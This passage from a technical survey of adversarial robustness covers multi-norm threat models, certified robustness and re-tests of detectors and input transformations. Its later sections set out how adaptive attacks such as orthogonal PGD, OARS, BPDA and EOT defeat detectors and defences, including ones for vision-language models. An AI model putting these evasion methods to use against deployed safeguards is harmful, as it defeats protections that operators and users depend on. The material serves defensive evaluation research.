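TRADES loses its lead when the test moves from L∞ to L2, partly because the two budgets permit different images. On CIFAR-10, changing every value by the full L∞ budget of 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, far above the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker who changes a single value by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, stays within the L2 budget but makes a change about 16 times larger than L∞ permits. The two sets of images overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker limited by both budgets could change 254 values by 8/255 each, or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255.

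Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, add the usual L1 budget of 12. This lets an attack switch twelve values from fully off to fully on, which breaks both of the other limits. Croce and Hein tested an 18-layer network trained only on L∞ changes. It classified 48.1% of images correctly under L∞ attack and 59.8% under L2 attack, but only 7.7% under L1 attack.

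Even within one norm, robustness at one attack budget can fail to carry over to another. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same 18-layer design at several L∞ budgets and attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD. The network trained at 1/255 was 86.8% accurate against attacks at that budget and 20.5% accurate at 8/255. Training at 8/255 instead raised accuracy at 8/255 to 43.1% but lowered accuracy at 1/255 to 80.3%, mainly because the network made more mistakes on unaltered images.

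*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) separates this problem from ordinary sampling error. Let S be the threat model the designer used, T the one the model will face, and L the average loss under each. The hat marks an average over a finite sample:

$$L_T - \hat L_S = \underbrace{(L_T - L_S)}_{\text{gap between threat models}} + \underbrace{(L_S - \hat L_S)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

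Testing on more images reduces the sampling error, but neither more images nor a better attack algorithm for S changes the gap between T and S.

### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this gap is unavoidable. In their model, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers that stand in for pixel values:

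$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

There is one strong feature, x₀, and many weak ones that are each very slightly correlated with the label. With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03, and a single weak feature predicts the label 51.2% of the time. But the sum of all the weak features averages 300 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

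An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature against the label at once, which moves the average of their sum from 300 to −300. It can barely change x₀, which is always 1 or −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the sign of x₀, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore resists the L∞ attacker but not the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the sum.

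A cleverer classifier that combines the two kinds of feature does no better. The theorem is that every classifier's two error rates average at least 1/2. The proof uses one attack on each kind of feature. The first lowers each weak feature of the examples labelled +1 by 2η. Their strong feature still looks like +1, but their weak features now have exactly the distribution that belongs to −1. The second reverses the strong feature of the examples labelled −1, so they too have a strong feature that looks like +1 and weak features that look like −1. The two groups are now statistically identical but have opposite labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same holds with the labels exchanged. Accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and a classifier that scores 95% against one scores 5% against the other. Always answering "+1" gets 50%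 against both.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If the attacker can move the strong feature to N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

### How much of this holds for real images

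Tramèr and Boneh warn that their data model is much simpler than real data, and their experiments test how well its conclusions hold on real data. They trained some networks on a single attack type and others on whichever attack type did the most damage to each image. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test images that each network classified correctly.

| Data and training | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All at once |
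|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ only | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| MNIST, L1 only | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 | 0.0 |
| MNIST, L2 only | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 | 0.4 |
| MNIST, worst of the three | 71.7 | 62.6 | 56.0 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ only | 71.0 | 16.4 | – | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L1 only | 53.4 | 66.2 | – | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of the two | 65.7 | 62.5 | – | 61.1 |

The networks trained only on L∞ behave much as the theorem suggests, but the network in the last row does not. Under the theorem, 65.7% in L∞ would leave at most 34.3% in L1, but this network reached 62.5%. At these budgets (4/255 in L∞, half the usual size, and about 7.8 in L1), photographs evidently contain features that survive both attacks. Covering both still involved a modest trade-off. Without one, a single network could have classified 66.2% of images correctly under both attacks, the score of the best L1 specialist, and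 this one fell five points short.

So the theorem rules out any general claim that L∞ robustness brings L1 robustness, because such a claim would have to hold for this data too. It doesn't show how much robustness a particular photograph classifier will lose, which also depends on training. Wang and colleagues try to reduce the conflict between norms by training separate learners for L∞ and L2 and merging their parameters. The conflict remains large when more attack types are included. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended models on nine attack types and found that all of them did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

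Quantitative predictions based on linear models have been more accurate. Croce and Hein show that if an arbitrary classifier resists every L1 change up to 12 and every L∞ change up to 8/255, it is guaranteed to resist L2 changes only up to about 0.22. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so if the boundary avoids both sets of changed images, it also avoids every weighted average of them. Their formula for this larger region gives an L2 radius of about 0.61, which exceeds the usual limit of 0.5. Croce and Hein conjectured that networks would come close to the linear case, and retrained their L∞ network on only L1 and L∞ changes for three passes through the data. Accuracy against L2 changes rose from 59.8% to 68.1%, slightly above the 67.0% and 67.1% of two methods that also trained on L2 changes. Accuracy against L1 changes rose from 7.7% to 48.7%, while accuracy against L∞ changes fell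 by four points.

An attacker can also mix attack types within one image, for example by combining half an L∞ budget with half a rotation. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for linear classifiers, mixing two Lp norms is no more effective than using the better one alone. In their data model, mixing L∞ changes with rotations does help the attacker, under mild conditions on the weights. Their CIFAR-10 networks followed this pattern fairly well. Mixing L∞ and L1 lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing L∞ with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, mixing L∞ with rotations and shifts lowered a network's accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%. Testing a defence against every attack type separately can therefore overstate its accuracy against an attacker who combines them.

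Other theory also matches experiments only in part. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) predicts how errors fall as the training set grows or the signal becomes stronger relative to noise. Under PGD attacks in the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, robust accuracy dropped but the predicted pattern remained. Simple models seem to predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size.

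### What a weak attack selects for

All of this assumes that the attacks find any adversarial examples that exist. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) makes the assumption explicit with a "perfect attack oracle", a procedure that either finds a permitted change that causes an error or correctly reports that none exists. With one oracle per attack type, a designer can cover several types by calling each in turn. Real attack algorithms for large networks have no such guarantee, and their failures are systematic.

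Uesato and colleagues explain why with their notion of obscurity, the gap left by adversarial examples that an attack misses. When the loss simply counts errors, their definition can be rearranged:

$$\text{measured robust accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} + \text{obscurity}$$

A defence's score reflects both its real robustness and how well it hides its weaknesses from the attack. Real robustness is hard to increase, whereas one awkward preprocessing step can hide a lot. A researcher who tests with a weak attack and keeps the highest-scoring defence is therefore likely to choose one that scores well mainly by hiding its weaknesses, even without intending to.

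In Uesato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, the ranking of two defences reversed when the attack changed. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to make each image more typical of the training data, had scored 75% in a replication of its original test, while an adversarially trained network scored 47%. They then attacked PixelDefend with SPSA, an algorithm that needs no gradients. SPSA shifts the image slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compares the two losses, and averages many such comparisons to estimate which way to move. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to about 10%. The adversarially trained network scored 51% against SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

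The top two defences in a 2017 competition show selection more clearly. The winner, a denoising network placed in front of the classifier, had withstood more than 100 attacks, all by attackers who didn't know the defence. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 fell from 75% to 0%. The runner-up, which resized and padded images at random, fell from 36% to about 1%. The competition concerned attackers without access to the model, and Uesato and colleagues accept that defences had made progress against such attackers. They also chose their five examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common it is. But they had said beforehand which defences they expected to be obscured, and adversarial training was the one exception.

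Training can also favour networks whose weaknesses are hard for gradient-based attacks to find. Tramèr and Boneh found that the first layer of their L∞-trained MNIST network mostly ignored pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black background with a value of 0, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't push them past that threshold. An L2 attacker can, but the strongest filters have a gradient of zero until the pixel crosses it, so PGD has almost no information about which pixels to raise. PGD in L2 left accuracy at 78.1%, while an attack that uses only the model's decisions cut it to 14.0%. An evaluator who broadened the test only by running PGD in L2 would have recorded 78.1% and wrongly concluded that the robustness carried over.

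### What a certificate proves

Certified robustness removes the dependence on attack algorithms altogether. The method that first scaled to ImageNet is randomised smoothing, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave it its exact guarantee. Start with any classifier f. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classify every noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Call this new classifier g. If f gives the top class with probability at least p_A, and every other class with probability at most p_B, then no change with L2 length below R alters the answer of g, where

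$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64.

The proof bounds how badly f could behave given those probabilities. With two classes, f correctly classifies a share p_A of the noise cloud around the image. An attacker moves the whole cloud by δ. In the worst case, f's errors lie directly in the path of that move, behind a flat boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. The wrong class gains a majority only when the centre of the cloud crosses this boundary, so any shorter move is safe, however the attacker found δ.

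In practice the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3.0, which are lower bounds on robust accuracy at those radii.

The guarantees from randomized smoothing are also narrow. Cohen and colleagues prove that if all we know about a classifier is its class probabilities under Gaussian noise, the set of changes with a guarantee is exactly an L2 ball. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts an L2 radius to L∞ by dividing it by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.5 becomes 2.3/255. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it becomes a third of 1/255, less than the smallest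 change an ordinary image file can store. Certifying the usual 8/255 at that size would require an L2 radius of 12.2.

Using a different kind of noise doesn't easily avoid this limit. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves for a broad class of noise distributions that the largest certifiable L∞ radius shrinks like 1/√d, and that Gaussian noise already achieves this, up to a constant. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows a similar limit. For a fixed L∞ budget, the noise must grow with the number of pixels until it hides the image's content. Cohen and colleagues had pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise, which helps with the L2 radius. These results limit only what smoothing can prove, and a network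 may well resist L∞ changes that no smoothing certificate covers.

Certificates for separate norms don't show how many images are safe in all of them, either. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) notes that if half the images fail in one norm and the other half fail in another, no image is safe from both attackers. Guarantees for L1 and L∞ on the same image imply a guarantee for every norm in between. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) bases a training method on that fact, but the method works only for small networks and fairly small perturbation budgets.

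### When the budget changes the label

A larger certified radius can be a defect. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied an MNIST classifier proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. That limit is very large, since a limit of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image a uniform grey. They looked for changes within the limit that make a human reader see a different digit. Their algorithm slightly rotates and shifts training digits of other classes, picks the one closest to a test digit, and moves the test digit towards it as far as the limit allows.

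In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the model's answer stays the same. Forty people labelled the images. On 100 images made by the algorithm, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 that one of the researchers had edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, and the usual robustness score would count most of these answers as successes.

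This happens because the norm does not match what people see. In one ImageNet example, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is barely visible. If a model's label stays the same under every change of that length, it will be wrong for the pineapple, but if some of those changes can alter the label, the noise may alter it too. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure without this problem would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because anyone with such a measure could label a new image by finding the closest labelled image.

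MNIST makes such insensitivity easy to learn. Its digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features such as the number of bright pixels predict the label better than they should. These features also remain predictive under large L∞ changes. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data brought the models' predictions closer to the human labels, though models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

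The effect appears in a milder form for photographs at the standard budget. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack on their best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 and showed people images that had fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label. The figure is rough because the study was small and the images came from attacks on one unusually robust network. It still weakens the case for L∞ as a minimum requirement, which assumed that every image within the budget keeps its label. People would score around 90% on this test, so the network's 74% is about 16 points below human performance, rather than the 26 points the benchmark suggests.

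## Re-testing detectors of adversarial images

A defence can detect adversarial images and refuse to classify them, instead of trying to classify them correctly. For years most researchers assumed that this was the easier task. Most detectors work in one of three ways. Some use a second network trained to tell adversarial images from clean ones. Some run a statistical test on the classifier's internal features, for example by checking how closely they resemble those of training images with the same label. Others blur the image or add noise to it and compare the classifier's predictions before and after, on the assumption that an adversarial label is more likely to change than a correct one.

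Fixed attacks are a poor test of all three because they leave traces that an attacker could easily have avoided. PGD keeps raising the loss, so the classifier ends up far more confident in the wrong label than it normally is in a right one. C&W searches for the smallest change that works, so its images sit just across the boundary between two classes, where a little noise changes the label. A detector can catch both attacks by checking for unusual confidence and for labels that change too easily under noise, but an image can fool a classifier without either trait.

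Tramèr and colleagues re-tested The Odds are Odd, a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how far the class scores shift. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in L∞. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to make each attacked image's class scores match those of a clean image from another class. Every attacked image fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When they also averaged the attack over random noise, detection fell to 0%, lower than the detector's false-alarm rate on clean images.

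An attacker can do well without knowing that a detector exists. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, attacked each image with four different loss functions and credited the detector only if it caught every version that fooled the classifier. One detector they tested, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image. To catch 95% of L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 that used the standard loss, it had to reject 25.1% of clean images, compared with 64.8% under the stricter count. Most of the increase came from a single loss, which pushes the image towards the point where the classifier is least certain. With that loss alone, the detector had to reject 67.6% of clean images, so adding one well-chosen attack mattered more than adding several.

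### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and attacked with their own L2 algorithm, with a target label for each image. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know about the detector and attacks only the classifier. The second knows everything about both. The third knows the type of detector and how the designer trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.

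A detector could still be useful if it forced the attacker to make larger, more visible changes, so Carlini and Wagner also measured the average L2 length of the successful changes. On MNIST, the average was 2.05 without a detector.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds; length 2.26 on MNIST |
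| Second network that reads the image | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds; length 2.31 on MNIST |
| Second network that reads hidden layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds; length rises from 0.169 to 0.227 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds using only the leading components |
| Classifier limited to the leading components | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
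| Principal components of hidden layers | Catches 62% on MNIST with 37% false alarms | – |
| Statistical comparison of two sets of images | Misses sets of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Density of training images with similar features | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds; length 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement when random units are switched off | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time; length 3.68 on MNIST |
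| Blurring the image | Removes 80% of barely successful attacks on MNIST | Succeeds with no increase in length |

Principal components are patterns ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The detector that used them on raw images worked on MNIST because the borders of its digit images are nearly always black, and C&W leaves faint marks there. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border. The hidden-layer network had caught 99% of attacks by FGSM and by an older algorithm that changes a few pixels, so even its result against an unaware attacker depended heavily on which algorithm the attacker used.

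For several of the attacks with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into one function with an extra class. Let the classifier give scores Z_F to N ordinary classes, and let the detector give a score Z_D that is positive when it judges an image adversarial. The merged function leaves the N ordinary scores as they are and adds one for the extra class:

$$G_{N+1}(x) = M(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big)$$

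where M(x) is the highest of the ordinary scores.

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 8. If the detector gives 0.5, the extra class scores 12, the highest score, so G rejects the image. If the detector gives −0.5, the extra class scores only 4 and G keeps the classifier's label. This requires the highest ordinary score to be positive. An attacker can run C&W on G as if it were any other classifier. If G labels an image "dog", the classifier has also labelled it "dog" and the detector has accepted it.

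Multiplying by the highest score keeps the extra class on the same scale as the others. Otherwise C&W's search for the constant c would fail, because no value of c works well when one part of the loss varies by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner's first merged attack on the dropout detector, which measures disagreement when random units are switched off, failed for this reason, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then dropped the merged function and searched for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once, which succeeded 98% of the time. A designer who stopped testing after the first adaptive attack would have published a detector that seemed to work.

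The attacker with partial knowledge did nearly as well. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained a copy of the extra-class system on one half, and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the real system 98% of the time. The changes to them had an average length of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither system had a detector. Against the dropout detector, 90% of the images made on a copy succeeded, and making the changes 15% longer raised that to 98%.

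Carlini and Wagner consider the dropout detector the only one of the ten they did not completely break. It forced attackers to make changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, although people still couldn't see them. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released code, and they found the hidden-layer network very hard to train, so some of the figures may understate how well the original detectors worked. This uncertainty matters less for the attacks with full knowledge of the detector, where nearly every image succeeded.

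### Wasted budget

Later designers often did attack their own detectors, usually by minimising a weighted sum of two terms, one for fooling the classifier and one for fooling the detector:

$$L(f, x', t) + \lambda\, g(x')$$

Here t is the label the attacker wants, and g is negative when the detector accepts the image. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain why this often fails in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. The search can keep improving one term after that term is already good enough. It may use most of the budget to raise the detector's confidence that an image is clean while the classifier still gives the right label. They call this perturbation waste. Tuning λ helps, but the best value isn't known in advance and may change during the search for a single image.

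Their solution was to work on only one goal at a time. The selective version follows the classifier's gradient until the classifier gives the wrong label, then the detector's gradient, and switches back if the label is lost. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, however, so each step may undo the last. The orthogonal version removes the part of the step that would disturb the other goal. When the classifier is the current goal, the direction is

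$$\nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence adds weak points to the classifier during training, so that attacks exploit them and become easy to recognise. Dense layer analysis trains a second network on hidden activations. The sensitivity detector compares the classifier's output with that of another classifier that first transforms the image. The steganalysis detector uses methods for finding hidden messages in pictures. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded with an L∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.6/255, when the detectors had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

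| Detector | Original tests | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% |

At 8/255, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. The designers of the honeypot and dense-layer detectors confirmed that the images evaded their systems. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original detector's final stage with a small neural network. Wasted budget can't explain the whole difference between the old and new results, since the dense-layer and steganalysis papers reported testing only five and four existing attacks, respectively. The dense-layer row also shows why Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly. An evaluator who ran only the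 orthogonal version at the smaller budget would have missed more than half of the successful attacks.

Designers have since tried to train detectors to withstand such attacks. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) applies adversarial training to the detector itself, updating it on images made to evade it.

### Is detection really easier?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector can be turned into a good classifier for half the budget. A system counts as robust on an image here if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every changed version within distance ε. The new classifier works as follows:

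1. Run the detector system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search for any image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

If an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2, the search must find at least one accepted image, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the attacked image. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked image, and so within ε of the original. Since the detector system is robust up to ε, it labels that image correctly. In coding theory, the same argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

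The new classifier is far too slow to use, because step 2 means searching an enormous space of images. But it needs no extra training data, so Tramèr could use it to check whether claims about detectors were plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to have 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of up to 2.9. This would imply a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Of the 14 detectors he examined, 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best of the time, and none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. One MNIST detector was claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could often substitute a different digit.

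The theorem doesn't prove any of these claims false, since slow classifiers may be able to be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr thinks this unlikely with current methods, because adversarially trained networks already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that robustness is limited by data rather than computing power. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is proven, also fit the theorem closely. A certified detector reached 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier reached 39% at half that perturbation size. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because unlimited computing power could make certification much easier.

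The argument also requires a proper distance between images, under which going from one image to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The usual measure of an adversarial patch's size breaks this rule, so the argument doesn't cover patches, which are patterns confined to one region of a picture.

Passing Tramèr's check is not evidence that a detector works. *The Odds are Odd* passed because its claims implied 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% reached by the best classifier, yet its detection rate had already fallen to zero in the re-test. Tramèr's measure also counts a rejected attack as a complete success for the defender. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a penalty for rejecting changed images, because a system that refuses to answer whenever someone makes a tiny change may be safe but not very useful.

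### Recent detectors

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is still large. *VoteAlign*, a detector for models that process images and text together (vision-language models), caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it. It wrongly flagged only 27 of 100,000 normal images, which would be valuable in a busy service, since a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject 5,000.

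The verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far did far worse, but it was tested against attacks aimed at it. With a threshold that flags 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it caught 38.8% of PGD attacks and only 2.7% of C&W-style attacks in L2, so it was less likely to flag a C&W image than a clean one. Their L∞ result is believable because it is modest enough to pass Tramèr's check easily. Subtracting the verifier's misses (57.2%), its false alarms (5.6%) and the classifier's ordinary errors (7.0%) leaves a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255. This implies that a slow classifier could reach about 30% robust accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% that Tramèr cited.

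Other designers have also begun to report poor results for their own detectors. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an attack on the full system, the detector on its own kept robust accuracy at only 21% to 23%. *GraphRectify* (2026) also uses attacks that target both the classifier and the detector.

*SpaNN* (2025) presents a new patch detector and an adaptive attack against it, then runs the same attack on earlier detectors. Two of them, Jedi and Themis, detected far fewer patches than their own papers had reported under adaptive attacks, even though this attack was not tuned to either. Attacks tuned to Jedi or Themis would presumably do at least as well.

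For multimodal models, the adaptive tests come from the detectors' own designers. *MirrorCheck* (2024) takes the model's description of an image, generates a new image from it, and compares the two. If an attack has made the model describe a cat as a bus, the generated image won't match the original. The designers considered an attacker who knows every component and tries to make the two images look alike to the detector. The model's text output consists of separate words, which interrupts the gradient, so an attack could fail because the detector is good or because the attacker's search worked poorly. A randomised version of MirrorCheck detected 65% to 99% of attacks, depending on the attack and the model. *VALD* (2026), another detector for large vision-language models, is tested on three standard attacks with their usual settings.

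### When the attacker can't see the detector

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can get past it even if it is nearly perfect. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) gives the example of a fixed detector that catches 99.9% of attacks. An attacker can make 3,000 adversarial images, test them all in private, and submit only those that pass. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 95%. The paper proposes choosing a detector at random for each input from a very large family, so that the attacker can't check in advance which images will pass. Private testing then no longer guarantees success, but the attacker can still look for images that fool most of the family, much as Carlini and Wagner did with the dropout detector.

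Detection is more promising against attackers who can only send images to a service and read its answers. Many black-box attacks send thousands of nearly identical images to work out how to change the original. A stateful detector stores past queries and compares each new query with them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) explains that if the match is too close, the service can reject the query or ban the account. One such detector, Blacklight, cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

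An adaptive attack removed this advantage too. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, 2023) describes OARS, which first sends queries to learn how similar two images must be before the detector reacts, then keeps later queries different enough to avoid detection. Adding OARS to six common black-box attacks raised their success rate against recent stateful detectors from almost 0% to almost 100%.

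Newer stateful detectors seem to hold up better, though so far the evidence comes from their designers. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that its detector stopped all six OARS-boosted attacks tested, after an average of about three queries, while Blacklight and another older detector let through 37% to 100%. OARS produced adversarial examples against the detector proposed in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), but only by adding a lot of noise. In the same paper's ImageNet tests, one attack on Blacklight succeeded 35% of the time and needed about 23,000 queries when it did. Slowing an attack this much can be worthwhile even if it can still succeed, particularly where accounts cost money or the operator limits queries.

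Stateful detectors, which look for series of similar queries, offer little protection against an attacker who develops adversarial images on other models. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial images on publicly available models and found that the images also fooled commercial vision-language models. Such an attacker may need to send the target only one image, so the detector would have no series to find.

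## Re-testing input transformations

An input transformation alters every image and passes the result to the classifier, whereas a detector can refuse an image. Designers have tried JPEG compression, rounding pixel values to fewer levels, random resizing, and rebuilding the image with a generative model, called purification. All of these rely on adversarial changes being so precisely arranged that slightly altering the image makes them ineffective. An attacker who knows about the transformation can search for changes that still work after it, but many transformations also happen to break the methods attackers use for this search.

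### Rounding to eight levels

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest of eight levels:

$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(7x)}{7}$$

Values of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.40 all become 3/7, or about 0.43. Since a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the output, the gradient of g is zero everywhere except at the boundaries between levels, where it doesn't exist. PGD multiplies the classifier's gradient by the gradient of g, gets zero for every pixel, and never leaves its starting point, which makes the defence look very robust to the evaluator.

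Adversarial examples still exist after rounding. The boundary between rounding to 2/7 and rounding to 3/7 is at about 0.357. An attacker who lowers a pixel from 0.37 to 0.34, which the usual budget of 8/255 allows, therefore lowers the output from 0.43 to 0.29, so rounding turns a change of 0.03 into one of 0.14. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 44% of them are close enough to a boundary for a change within the budget to push them across it.

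Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA for such cases. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, rounding included. When computing the gradient backwards, the attacker pretends that g(x) = x, which has a gradient of one:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x))) \;\approx\; \nabla_z L(f(z))\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Replacing the rounding staircase with a straight line in the backward pass is reasonable because both climb from 0 to 1 over the same range. The approximate gradient is wrong at any single point, but it gives the direction to push each pixel, and after enough steps many of the pixels near a rounding boundary cross it. BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, and it usually has to keep the real rounding in the forward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes made the attack many times weaker or completely useless against two of the defences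 they tested.

JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of wave patterns within small blocks instead of pixel values. The identity works as a stand-in there as well. Other defences need a better stand-in, such as thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 with ten levels becomes 1111110000. For this defence, the attack replaces each hard switch from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp.

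### Averaging over random draws

Randomness causes a different problem. One ImageNet defence takes a picture 299 pixels wide, resizes it to a random width between 299 and 330, and pads it with a border to 331. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attack that computes its gradient from one combination tunes the image to it, but the defence then draws another.

EOT averages the gradient over several draws t₁, …, tₙ at every step:

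$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)))\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)))$$

Following the average moves the attacker towards a change that works on most draws. The attacker takes fresh draws at each step, so does not need to try all 12,528 combinations. The designers of the resizing defence had attacked a small fixed set of combinations and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong on all ten of ten draws.

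Some transformations are random and also have no useful gradient. Image quilting, for example, replaces small patches of the picture with patches from clean pictures. To attack such transformations, the attacker uses BPDA to estimate a gradient for each random draw, then averages the estimates.

### Nine defences from one conference

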